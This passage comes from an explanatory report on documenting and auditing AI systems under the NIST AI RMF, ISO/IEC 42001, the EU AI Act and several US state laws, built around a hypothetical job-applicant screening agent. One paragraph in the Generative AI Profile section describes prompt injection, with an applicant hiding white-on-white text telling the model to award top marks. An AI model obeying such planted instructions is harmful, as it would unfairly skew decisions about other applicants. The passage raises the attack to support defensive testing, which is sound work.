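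Under MAP 2.2, the organisation documents the system's knowledge limits and how people will use and oversee its output. The documentation has to give those people enough information to make decisions, which is a fairly demanding standard. A recruiter needs to know that the agent often misreads foreign qualifications, but doesn't need a long account of language model architecture. Under MAP 3.5, the organisation defines, assesses and documents the process for human oversight. Companies easily overlook the assessment. If recruiters approved all of the last 1,000 rejections that the agent referred to them, the agent might be excellent, or the recruiters might have stopped reading the cases.

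The main subcategory for data is MAP 2.3. It covers how the organisation collected and selected data, including whether the data are representative and suitable. It also covers construct validation, which means checking that a measurement captures what it is meant to. For example, the agent's score is supposed to reflect how well an applicant would do the job. If the vendor tuned the agent to agree with past hiring decisions, the score may instead reflect how closely the applicant resembles the people the employer used to hire.

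None of the 72 subcategories mentions provenance, the history of where data came from and what people did to them, by name. MAP 2.3 and MAP 4.1 come close. MAP 4.1 covers the legal risks of a system's components, including outside data. Elsewhere in the framework, NIST says that keeping the provenance of training data can help with transparency and accountability. The employer can trace the old applications it uses for testing but not the text that trained the rented model, and its vendor probably can't trace that text either. The best available entry would list what the employer asked its suppliers, what they answered and what remains unknown.

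Under MAP 1.5, the subcategory that matters most for the rest of the framework, the organisation determines and documents its risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it is ready to bear to reach its objectives. Under MAP 5.1, it documents the likelihood and size of each possible effect, good or bad, which can then be compared with that tolerance. NIST suggests basing these estimates on past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders, among other sources.

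### Behaviour

MEASURE 2 is the longest category, with thirteen subcategories. Many correspond to the qualities NIST wants in a trustworthy system: validity and reliability, safety, security, accountability, explainability, privacy and fairness. Under MEASURE 2.1, the organisation documents its test sets, metrics and details of its testing tools. Under MEASURE 2.3, it shows how the system performs in conditions similar to actual use. MEASURE 2.4 covers monitoring once the system is in use. Under MEASURE 2.5, the organisation demonstrates that the system is valid and reliable and documents how far the results generalise. MEASURE 2.11 covers fairness and bias.

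Explaining the system is harder. Under MEASURE 2.9, the organisation explains, validates and documents the model and interprets the system's output in context. NIST distinguishes explainability, which concerns the mechanism that produces an output, from interpretability, which concerns what the output means for the system's purpose. The employer can improve interpretability, for example by recording that applicants who scored above 70 usually passed the interview. It can't examine the mechanism, but NIST accepts that an organisation may manage this risk by describing how the system functions in terms suited to the reader. The employer should state in the documentation that this description, though useful, doesn't explain individual decisions.

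MEASURE 1.1 asks an organisation to start with its most significant risks and document any that it will not or cannot measure. The resulting list is unusually helpful to directors, who could read it in a few minutes and learn which risks the test report does not cover. But a company can abuse the subcategory by listing an awkward risk and then doing nothing more about it.

Under Manage, the organisation decides how to act on the findings. Under MANAGE 1.4, it documents the risks that remain after mitigation, for both the system's buyers and its users. MANAGE 2.4 calls for working mechanisms to override or deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and for people to understand their responsibilities for doing so. The monitoring plan in MANAGE 4.1 includes appeals, overrides, incident response and change management. Under MANAGE 4.3, the organisation tells those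 affected about incidents and errors and documents how it tracked and repaired them.

In May 2026, NIST brought together more than 400 people to discuss incidents involving AI, which its newer publications call "super intelligence" or SI. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection and the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users as needing further work. For the screening agent, the employer should settle by contract who keeps which evidence.

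### Four records for the screening agent

An organisation can document the same subcategory in a way that an auditor can test, or only to fill in a form. Suppose the employer documents one subcategory from each function.

"Senior leadership is committed to the responsible use of AI" would be an empty record for GOVERN 2.3, on executive responsibility, because nobody could show it to be false. In a usable record, the employer writes that the chief operating officer approved the agent for warehouse and call-centre jobs on 3 March, after reading the February test report. She accepted that it might wrongly reject up to 8% of qualified applicants. She did not allow it to reject anyone for a management job without a recruiter's review. Her approval ends on 31 August, or earlier if the vendor changes the model.

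For MAP 2.2, which covers knowledge limits and oversight, the employer should record that the agent scores applications with foreign qualifications or long career gaps inconsistently. It should also record that all of these go to a recruiter, who reads the application and notes a decision before seeing the agent's score. These details are more useful than the common statements that the agent "may make mistakes" and that "a human remains in the loop", because an auditor could pull fifty such applications from the decision log and check whether the recruiter followed the process.

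An organisation might write "extensive testing confirmed 93% accuracy" in its test record for MEASURE 2.1. That number could come from a test in which two recruiters, without seeing the agent's answers, judged 1,000 old applications for warehouse and call-centre jobs and found 400 of the applicants qualified. The tester submitted each application once to a named version of the agent, which rejected 28 of the 400, or 7%. With a sample of that size, the true rejection rate for qualified applicants is probably between about 5% and 10%.

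The chief operating officer's limit was 8%, so the result does not show whether the agent meets it. A director who reads both records can ask why she approved the agent without a larger test. The director could also ask for repeated runs, since the tester submitted each application only once. A director who read only the sentence about 93% accuracy would not have seen either problem.

A usable entry for MANAGE 2.4, on deactivation, names the executive who can stop the agent and the deputy who can act for her. It lists the steps for withdrawing the agent's access to the applicant database and the conditions that require a stop, such as an impact ratio below 0.8 over a month. It also covers what happens to applications already in the queue. The usual entry, "the system can be disabled at any time", includes none of this. A usable entry also gives the result of a trial. On 12 May the agent stopped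 eleven minutes after the order, and three rejection emails went out in the meantime. An embarrassing detail like that suggests the record is real, because people who invent records rarely think to include one.

These usable records are all short. They contain dates, versions, numbers and named people so that someone else can check whether they are true. Internal audit decides how to do that checking.

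### What the Generative AI Profile adds

A profile adapts the framework to a particular technology, sector or use. The Generative AI Profile, NIST AI 600-1, is dated 26 July 2024 on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page. It covers AI that produces text, images or other content, including the screening agent's language model. The profile describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and suggests just over 200 actions, each attached to a numbered subcategory of the main framework.

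Several of the twelve risks apply directly to the agent. One is confabulation, in which a model confidently produces false content. When summarising an application, the agent might credit the applicant with a degree she doesn't have. Another, which NIST calls human-AI configuration, includes people relying too heavily on a system's output. Information security covers prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the model will read. An applicant could add white text on a white background telling the model to give the application top marks. The profile also covers "value chain" risk, which arises when a company builds on components whose origins it can't trace.

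A generic test record under MEASURE 2.1 might contain none of this. Using the profile, the employer would add a test with hidden instructions, a comparison of the agent's summaries with the applications, and a list of components and their suppliers. The profile also warns against judging a system's abilities from narrow or anecdotal tests, which vendor demonstrations usually are.

The profile's age is a weakness, because NIST wrote it mainly for generated content, when few companies let language models take actions in their software. An employer whose agent rejects applicants and sends emails also needs to record the agent's permissions and actions, and will have to work out most of those records from the general subcategories.

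### Where the revision stands

Version 1.0 is the only finished version of the framework. Version 2.0 is still a draft, though some websites describe it as published. NIST (2026) released the draft, called the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", on 9 December 2026 as the successor to version 1.0 and asked for public comment. The diagram with the announcement still has the same four functions. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), last revised in September 2026, lists the framework under its old name.

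The revision has both political and technical origins. The White House AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. This would affect fairly little in the Core of version 1.0. The heading of GOVERN 3 covers diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and GOVERN 3.1 and MAP 1.2 call for diverse teams. Neither misinformation nor climate change appears in the 72 subcategories, though MEASURE 2.12 covers environmental impact. The plan does not mention tests for fairness and bias, and the employer's duties under discrimination law don't depend on what NIST publishes.

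Renumbering could cause more practical trouble. GOVERN 3.2, which covers the roles of people and AI systems, is under the diversity heading and might move if that heading is removed. NIST's numbering rules reserve a new first number for major revisions, so the final version 2.0 will probably do more than delete words. A record that cites "GOVERN 3.2" should therefore also cite the version, or an auditor reading it in 2028 may look up the wrong requirement.

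NIST is also planning a profile for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) set out its aims on 7 April. Operators often need systems that behave predictably, get worse gradually instead of failing all at once, and fail safely. The planned profile would help them state these needs in a form their suppliers can act on. One of the note's examples is a diagnostic assistant with an "AI bill of materials", a list of the system's components that helps people trace its recommendations. The note is a plan and a request for ideas, so operators can't follow the profile yet, but an employer could already ask its vendor for a bill of materials.

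### No pass mark, certificate or standard form

NIST deliberately left out three things that an auditor would look for.

NIST does not prescribe risk tolerance, and it leaves the choice of metrics and their exact threshold values to human judgement. It comes closest to a prohibition when it advises organisations to stop developing or using a system whose risks they judge unacceptable, for example because severe harm is already occurring, until they can manage those risks.

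There is also no certificate for following the framework. A vendor that advertises its agent as "NIST AI RMF compliant" is usually reporting its own opinion, and because organisations may select subcategories, a buyer can't tell from the phrase which ones the vendor considered. The employer should ask for the list of subcategories, the version and the name of whoever checked. A company that wants its AI management system certified needs a certifiable standard such as ISO/IEC 42001.

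Finally, the framework does not prescribe a form of evidence. "Documented" could mean a signed test report with the raw results attached or a paragraph on an internal web page that anyone can edit. NIST does not specify how long to keep a record or who must sign it. Sector regulators can be more specific. For example, the US bank regulator gives examiners a framework with separate parts on documentation and auditability, internal audit, and sorting systems into risk tiers (OCC, 2026).

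In an early concept paper, open for comment until January 2022, NIST proposed an AI framework made up of a Core, Profiles and Tiers. In its older cybersecurity framework, tiers describe how rigorous an organisation's risk practices are. The final AI framework has only the Core and Profiles, so it gives boards no scale for judging whether their company's practices are basic or advanced.

### Can a company comply on paper?

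Critics of voluntary guidance argue that a company can satisfy it with documents alone, and the framework's wording gives them ample grounds. Under MEASURE 2.11, an organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. A company that tests its agent, finds that it rejects nearly every applicant over fifty and files the report has done what that subcategory calls for. Other subcategories would require the company to act, but it may choose which subcategories to apply and decide how serious the finding is. NIST concedes part of this argument, warning that people can oversimplify or game measurements and that using the framework alone will not create the right incentives.

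The provision for independent review is also mild. Under MEASURE 1.3, internal experts can do the review if they were not the system's front-line developers. A colleague from another team would therefore qualify, although such a review would not usually be called an audit.

There is still a good case for flexibility. A 7% error rate might be acceptable for sorting marketing emails, questionable for rejecting job applicants and intolerable for calculating drug doses, so any single limit would be too strict for some AI systems and too lax for others. For many risks, NIST could not have justified a limit because it found no consensus on reliable ways to measure them. Fixed limits would also have become outdated. One that seemed ambitious for the language models of January 2023 would be trivial for today's, and companies would have had little reason to do better than it required. Flexibility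 also lets a small firm adopt only the ten subcategories it needs, whereas a mandatory set of 72 might have led it to ignore the framework or buy ready-made templates.

Structure has some value even without thresholds. The trade publication Reworked argues that the framework moves the conversation "out of Slack and into a system" and provides a structure for recording the answers, though it doesn't solve a company's problems. That modest claim seems right, because once the recruitment department has had to write down the agent's purpose and limits, other people can disagree with what it wrote.

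These arguments justify the lack of a universal pass mark, but not a company's failure to set its own, and much of the dispute comes from confusing the two. Where no law or industry rule sets a limit, NIST says that organisations should define a reasonable risk tolerance themselves. MAP 1.5 calls for the organisation to document that tolerance, and MEASURE 2.6 calls for it to show that the system's remaining safety risk does not exceed it. An organisation that can't produce a limit has skipped a step, and its managers can't use the framework's flexibility as a defence. NIST also accepts that where nobody can settle on a tolerance, a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable.

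The framework does not prevent a company from setting its own limit too generously. The employer might have chosen 8% because the agent was likely to pass it. A board can require someone other than the agent's owner to approve the limit, with a written reason, before the test. The approved limit gives an auditor a usable criterion, which a subcategory alone almost never does.

### Evidence on adoption and effect

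Good evidence on how many companies use the framework is scarce. Organisations don't register with NIST or report to it, so there is no official count. NIST points readers to examples of organisations that use or build on the framework, but these aren't a representative sample. A survey asking companies whether they "follow" the framework would also provide little evidence, because a company could say yes whether it applies all 72 subcategories or has only listed the four functions in a presentation.

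Evidence on single practices is more informative. In the NACD survey, few boards had looked for AI use in their companies. The share of companies with an inventory is probably higher, since management may have made one without involving the board. The survey still suggests that many boards haven't seen the inventory that GOVERN 1.6 calls for.

Evidence that the framework makes AI systems safer or fairer is weaker still. In 2023 NIST left the evaluation of its effectiveness to future work. Companies that adopt a voluntary framework are probably more careful than others to begin with, so a better safety record among them would be little evidence that the framework helped. A company that starts recording incidents properly will also appear to have more of them. A convincing study would have to test the systems themselves, before and after their owners adopted the framework, and compare them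 with similar systems whose owners did not. Until someone does that, the case for the framework is the more modest one that an auditor can check a claim about an AI system much more easily if someone has written it down.

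## Which standards and laws turn these records into obligations?

A company that follows the NIST framework chooses which records to keep. ISO/IEC 42001 requires similar records for certification, and the EU AI Act will legally require them for hiring systems from 2 December 2027. Colorado and California have narrower rules that start on 1 January 2027, while Texas and the US bank supervisors mostly reward or encourage good records. Almost all of these regimes let companies test their own systems, but New York City's bias-audit law requires employers to get an independent audit of a hiring tool's results.

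### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles, procedures and reviews an organisation uses to control its AI. Adoption is voluntary, but a large customer may require it.

The requirements are in Clauses 4 to 10. The company first decides which activities the management system covers. Its top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. The company then assesses its risks, plans how to treat them, trains its staff, controls its documents and carries out the plans. It also has to run internal audits, hold management reviews and correct any problems they find. ISO/IEC 27001, the widely used standard for information security, has the same structure, so a company certified to that standard can reuse much of its paperwork.

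Annex A adds 38 controls under nine objectives, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), which compares the standard with the NIST framework and the AI Act. Two of the controls cover matters that NIST's 72 subcategories don't mention by name. One calls for a process to record where data came from, and the other calls for event logs, at least while a system is in use.

A company does not have to adopt all 38 controls, but it must list the ones it considers necessary in a Statement of Applicability and justify each control it includes or leaves out. A director would learn more from this statement than from the certificate. An employer that only buys AI could reasonably leave out controls on designing models, but it would struggle to justify leaving out the controls on suppliers when two other companies run most of its screening agent. The NIST framework also lets a company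 choose which parts to adopt, but does not require it to give reasons.

Besides the risk assessment, which covers threats to the company's own objectives, the standard calls for a separate impact assessment, which covers effects on individuals, groups and society. If the agent scores people with long career gaps too low, an employer with plenty of applicants might lose very little money, so its risk assessment could rate the problem as minor. The impact assessment should record that the agent may be shutting carers out of work. The standard doesn't set a limit on such harm, and the company decides what to do about it.

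### How a company gets the certificate

The certifier audits the company in two stages. In the first, its auditors read the documents, including the Statement of Applicability, and judge whether the company is ready for the second. In the second, they interview staff and sample records to see whether the company follows its own procedures. The company must correct any major failure before it is certified, but needs only a credible plan for correcting a minor one. Someone outside the audit team then decides whether to grant the certificate. Certificates typically last three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

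ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, bars them from selling advice on such systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements specific to AI, including what the audit team must know about the technology and how to calculate the length of an audit. Certifiers issued ISO/IEC 42001 certificates before it was published, so a buyer should ask whether the certifier worked to ISO/IEC 42006. The buyer should also ask whether a national accreditation body has checked this, because certificates can be issued without accreditation.

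The certificate covers the organisation's management system, not the behaviour of any one model. An auditor may confirm that a vendor has a procedure for fairness tests and followed it for the sampled systems, but doesn't normally rerun the tests. If the vendor has thirty AI systems and the auditor samples five at random, the screening agent has a one in six chance of being included. Two certified vendors could sell agents that wrongly reject 3% and 15% of qualified applicants, if each had assessed and accepted its own error rate.

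The rules for certifiers prohibit clients from putting the certification mark on a product or otherwise suggesting that the product itself conforms. A vendor that advertises an "ISO 42001 certified agent" misdescribes its certificate. The buyer should also read the scope printed on the certificate, since one for the vendor's customer-service products does not cover its hiring software.

### The vendor's duties under the EU AI Act

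The AI Act regulates particular uses of AI and assigns duties to companies by role. Here the vendor is the "provider", roughly the developer that sells a system under its own name, and the employer is the "deployer". Annex III of the Act lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only narrow tasks, but never those that profile people, so an agent that scores applicants would almost certainly be high-risk. A US vendor or employer comes under the Act if it uses the agent's output in the EU, for example to hire for a warehouse in Ireland.

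Article 11 makes the provider draw up technical documentation before it sells the system and keep the file up to date. Annex IV lists the contents:

- the system's purpose, versions and suppliers' components
- its design, the main design choices and the reasons for them
- the training data, including their provenance and how the provider selected and cleaned them
- the tests, with metrics for accuracy and possible discrimination
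- the system's limits, including its accuracy for particular groups of people
- the arrangements for human oversight, risk management and monitoring after sale

Annex IV of the EU AI Act is much more specific than the NIST framework. It requires test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

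Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation. The Act specifies some of what the log must contain for remote biometric identification, but not for hiring. A vendor could therefore read the Article loosely and log that its hiring agent processed an application without recording the score, which an auditor would need to investigate a complaint.

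Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it.

### The employer's duties

Under Article 26, the employer must follow the vendor's instructions for using the agent and have people with the necessary competence, training and authority oversee it. The employer must also monitor the agent and, if it sees a serious risk, suspend use and tell the vendor and the authorities. It must tell applicants that it uses the agent in decisions about them. It must keep any logs under its control for at least six months, although a rejected applicant may complain after that.

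Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before they first use a system. They must describe how they will use it, who might suffer harm, how people will oversee it and what happens if things go wrong, and then notify the authority of the results. The requirement mainly covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, though companies often assume that it applies to every high-risk system. A city council that hires with the screening agent would have to do the assessment. An ordinary private employer would not, but it would probably still need a data protection impact assessment under the EU's privacy law, the GDPR.

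An employer can also become a provider by accident. If its engineers set up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, they have turned it into a high-risk system, and the employer must then prepare the whole Annex IV file. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, requires the chatbot's original provider to give the employer documentation, information about known failure modes and technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system, and a cautious model company will presumably put that in its terms.

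The vendor is in a stronger position because it and the model company must agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. Companies that breach this rule can be fined. The Omnibus also now lets employers, under strict conditions, process sensitive data such as applicants' ethnicity to detect and correct discrimination. Without such data, an employer could not calculate an impact ratio by ethnic group.

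### When self-assessment is enough

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, the vendor can assess its own hiring agent. It checks its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the agent as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the agent in an EU database. An outside assessor, called a notified body, is required mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need outside assessment, such as medical devices.

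The CE mark on a hiring agent therefore records the vendor's own conclusion, not an auditor's. Self-assessment has a practical justification, since Europe has far too few qualified assessors to examine every high-risk system. Regulators can demand the file afterwards, and can fine breaches up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Buyers still have to ask whether anyone independent has tested the agent.

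European standards will eventually make self-assessment more consistent. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act (Data Protection Report, 2026). An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't give a vendor this presumption. Dhiman wants companies to use one body of evidence for all three regimes, but accepts that voluntary certification cannot replace legal conformity.

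### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Standards and national authorities were running late, so the EU postponed them a few days before the deadline. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and set two new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, education and credit scoring
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices

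The Act's first prohibitions and a duty to support staff in learning about AI have applied since February 2025, though that duty has since been softened.

An exemption for older systems could matter more than the delay. If a vendor puts its agent on the EU market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only if the agent's design later changes significantly. Other copies of the same type and model share the exemption. For public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch early and call every later change minor. The Omnibus does not specify whether replacing the agent's language model is a significant change. It probably should count, because a new model can alter every score, but a regulator or court will have to decide. An employer that buys an exempt agent can still ask for the Annex IV file in its contract.

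### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI in 2024. It would have required risk-management programmes, impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and following the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 would have helped a company defend itself. The law never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed its replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which drops all three requirements, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. According to *Colorado’s AI Act was repealed and replaced by SB 26-189* (Braidwood, 2026), the new law also drops the defence, so companies that adopted the NIST framework mainly for legal protection in Colorado will not get it.

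The new law covers technology that "materially influences" important decisions, including hiring. A developer must give each deployer a description of the system's intended uses, known limits and categories of training data, with instructions for monitoring and human review. The developer must also report significant updates. Both companies must keep records for at least three years, and the law suggests version identifiers and change logs. The law does not require either company to test the system for accuracy or fairness.

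The employer tells applicants beforehand that it uses the agent. Within thirty days of rejecting someone, it must describe the agent's role in plain language and explain how to get more information, correct mistaken data and ask for human review. The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, and must consider the evidence and not simply default to the agent's output. An auditor can check some of this from timestamps. A recruiter who reviews 140 rejections in an hour has spent about 26 seconds on each, which is hardly enough to read an application. But the employer owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which could excuse many failures to provide it.

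The law's definitions also generally exclude tools that only summarise information for a human reviewer, without a score, ranking or recommendation. A vendor might therefore remove the agent's score and keep its summary, although a summary that leaves out an applicant's best job can hurt her chances as much as a low score.

Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and companies usually get sixty days to correct a violation first. For the financial year to June 2027, the legislature budgeted $46,190 and assumed that the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. The law will be in force for only half of that year, but the budget is still clearly too small for the attorney general to inspect many files.

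In draft rules of 6 October, the attorney general kept the January start but promised to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a promise binds nobody, and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. The Chamber represents the businesses that would have to comply, but it is right that a company can't base its plans on enforcement discretion.

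### Texas and California

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits a few uses of AI, including developing or deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. An unequal effect on different groups isn't enough to prove intent, so an impact ratio of 0.6 would not by itself establish a violation, though it could still create legal risk under federal employment law. The act doesn't impose a general duty to keep records, but the attorney general can demand a description of a system's purpose, data, performance metrics, known limits and monitoring, which a company without records would have trouble providing.

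One of the defences in Texas's AI act applies when a company finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. Following NIST isn't enough on its own, so people overstate this protection when they call it a safe harbour for companies that do.

California's privacy regulator has issued rules on automated decisions for larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data. From 1 January 2027, these businesses must notify people before using automated decision-making technology for important decisions, explain its use on request and, with exceptions, let people opt out. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the thresholds in California and Colorado as "vastly different". California's rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement, while Colorado's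 apply when it materially influences a decision. Both sets of rules could apply if the screening agent rejects applicants on its own, but California's may not if a recruiter properly analyses each case and has the authority to decide.

Under one of California's exceptions, an employer need not offer an opt-out if it uses the tool solely to assess people's ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. This gives employers a reason to test, because the test record that NIST suggests can serve as legal evidence that they qualify. Businesses must also carry out a risk assessment and, from 2028, have a senior executive attest to the regulator under penalty of perjury that they did so. Separate California employment rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. They also make the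 quality and results of bias testing, or its absence, relevant in a discrimination case.

Federal law could still override state AI laws. The Trump administration has tried to pre-empt them, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists those efforts among the pressures behind Colorado's retreat. Elon Musk's xAI had also challenged Colorado's law in court, and in May Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the case might delay the replacement law. Braidwood, whose company sells AI compliance products, reported in June that no federal statute had pre-empted the state rules. On 20 November Zweifel-Keegan still expected both Colorado's and California's rules to take effect on 1 January.

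### Guidance for banks

US banks had followed the same supervisory guidance on models, SR 11-7, since 2011. On 17 April 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance is explicitly non-binding, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

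The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore gives banks detailed advice on validating a statistical model of loan defaults, but leaves them to choose suitable controls for a language model that answers customers or screens applicants. The regulators plan to request information on these newer systems, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

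Other companies could still borrow from the banking guidance. Banks keep an inventory of their models and generally validate each one before its first use. Models also face "effective challenge", which is criticism from people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and the standing to get them corrected. Internal auditors judge whether the validation was rigorous rather than repeating it. The same principles apply to models bought from vendors, even when the vendor withholds its code. An employer could ask for all of this in its own policy on the screening agent.

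### The regimes compared

| Regime and status | Who must act | What the check covers | Evidence it produces | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001: voluntary, available now | Any organisation that wants the certificate | The management system, with a sample of AI systems | Statement of Applicability, impact assessments, audit report, certificate | An outside certifier |
| EU AI Act, provider: from 2 December 2027 for hiring | The vendor | The agent's design, data, tests and oversight | Technical documentation, declaration of conformity | The vendor itself, with national authorities able to inspect |
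| EU AI Act, deployer: same date | The employer | How it uses and oversees the agent | Logs, notices and, for some deployers, a fundamental-rights assessment | National authorities |
| Colorado: from 1 January 2027 | Developers and deployers | Disclosure, notices and human review | Developer's documentation, version records, notices | The attorney general |
| Texas: in force | Developers and deployers | Prohibited uses, including intentional discrimination | Answers to official demands, and internal reviews used as a defence | The attorney general |
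| California privacy rules: automated-decision duties from 1 January 2027 | Larger businesses and heavy users of personal data | Decisions made without real human involvement | Notices, risk assessments, an executive's attestation | The business itself, with state regulators able to investigate |
| Bank model guidance: current but non-binding | Mainly banks above $30 billion in assets | Statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic | Inventory, validation and monitoring reports | The bank's validators and internal auditors, then bank examiners |

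ISO/IEC 42001 is the only regime in the table that always involves an outside auditor, who examines the organisation more than the agent. The AI Act requires the most documentation on the agent itself, but usually lets the vendor assess it. Buyers benefit most from having both the certificate and the documentation, but should still test the agent on their own applicants.

### Two files for one screening agent

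If the employer uses the agent to hire in Colorado, California and Ireland, the vendor and the employer should each keep a file, because neither could assemble the other's.

The vendor's file on the product contains the agent's intended use, its design, what the vendor knows about the training data, signed test reports for each version, and known weaknesses, such as difficulty with foreign qualifications. It also contains the instructions for human review, the notices of updates and the agreement with the model company. The employer won't see all of it, because Colorado lets a developer protect trade secrets and the AI Act entitles deployers to instructions for use but not to the full technical documentation. The employer's best chance to ask for more is before it signs the contract.

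The employer's file covers what happened to applicants. It contains the executive's approval, the recruiters' training records, the notices sent, the requests for human review and their outcomes, and tests on the kinds of job the employer fills. The employer should normally keep the decision log, which is the largest part of the file, for four years to satisfy California law, or longer if a complaint requires it. But privacy law in Ireland prohibits keeping personal data longer than necessary, so using one retention period for every country might be unlawful.

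Contracts can't move all of the responsibility from one company to the other. Colorado's law generally voids a clause that makes one company cover liability for the other's discrimination, and it requires courts to divide fault between them. Each company will therefore want to prove which version of the agent was running and what the other had been told about it. The employer should record the version number with every decision, because without it nobody can match a rejected applicant to the test report for the version that rejected her.

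## How does an internal auditor trace one AI system from approval to decision?

The employer's internal auditors have to check how accurately the vendor's and employer's files describe the screening agent. A practical way to do this is to follow the agent from the executive's approval down to individual decisions, which shows whether the company did what it wrote down. The auditors then pick some decisions and trace them back to the approval, which can reveal things the company did without recording them, such as a change to the agent's instructions that nobody approved.

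Suppose the audit takes place in July. The chief operating officer approved the agent on 3 March. It handles about 200 applications each working day, so it had made about 17,000 decisions by the end of June.

### The professional guidance

The IIA (2024) publishes an AI auditing framework with a checklist that it describes as a quick start for auditors to adapt. It has since added questionnaires for management, risk staff, the audit committee and the board, according to IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center*. The accounting firm Weaver warns in *AI Is Here* that the framework is harder to implement than to read.

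Tortosa Illana, Ausín Sánchez and other members of the IIA's Spanish institute have written a more practical work programme. *Internal Audit of Artificial Intelligence Applied to Business Processes* lists the controls a company should have and how the auditor should check each one. Many of the tests below adapt that list to the screening agent.

Two other bodies offer more general guidance. ISACA, the association of IT auditors, has issued a fifth edition of its IT audit framework, ITAF. COSO, a group of US accounting and auditing bodies, publishes a widely used internal control framework that covers the control environment, risk assessment, control activities, communication and monitoring. NJCPA's *Accounting & Auditing Knowledge Hub* lists February 2026 guidance from COSO on governing generative AI.

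### Design and operation

When a control fails, Tortosa Illana and colleagues tell auditors to work out whether its design is wrong or people aren't following it. For example, the employer requires recruiters to decide on applications with foreign qualifications or long career gaps before seeing the agent's score. To test the design, the auditor asks whether this rule would catch the agent's mistakes if everyone obeyed it, and walks one application through the process. If the software shows the score on the first screen, recruiters can't follow the rule, even with more training.

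To test whether recruiters follow the rule in practice, the auditor samples cases from the whole period. Suppose recruiters followed it in 24 of 25 cases from March but only 15 of 25 from June. An auditor who looked only at the combined figure of 78%, or sampled only a single week in March, would miss the decline. The employer may need more recruiters rather than a new rule.

### Finding the agent and the unlisted tools

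The auditor starts with the inventory entry, which should give the agent's purpose, owner, vendor and model supplier. To find tools missing from the inventory, the auditor needs sources that the inventory's keeper doesn't control, such as expense claims, network records and the settings of existing software.

Two separate searches also give a rough estimate of what both missed. Suppose expense claims reveal 30 AI tools and network records reveal 24, with 18 on both lists. The expense search found three-quarters of the tools on the network list. If it found the same share of all tools, the company has about 40. The two searches together found 36, so they missed about four. The true number could be higher, because neither search would find some tools, such as a free chatbot on a recruiter's own phone.

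A typical finding is that a regional recruiter has bought a CV summariser with a company card, so some applicants pass through a second AI system that nobody has tested.

### Confirming the owner and the approval

The auditor compares the decision log with the chief operating officer's signed approval, which lists the permitted jobs and sets an error limit and an end date. The first live decision should come after 3 March, and every job should be on the approved list. A computer can check all 17,000 entries in minutes, so the auditor has no reason to sample. The auditor also asks the chief operating officer, without warning, what risks she accepted and how she would stop the agent.

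Tortosa Illana and colleagues add checks on whether the people in charge are qualified and whether the company separates conflicting duties. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on fast hiring shouldn't set the agent's error limit.

Pilots often cause problems. For example, the auditor might find 600 decisions in the log from February, when the recruitment department was testing the agent on real applicants before anyone had approved it.

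### Tracing data and permissions

To trace the data, the auditor takes one application and compares its contents on the careers website, in the applicant database, in the text the agent received and in the summary the agent produced. Suppose an Irish applicant wrote in April that her last job ended on 03/11/2025, and the agent's software read the date as 11 March instead of 3 November. The error would make her career gap look almost eight months longer than it was.

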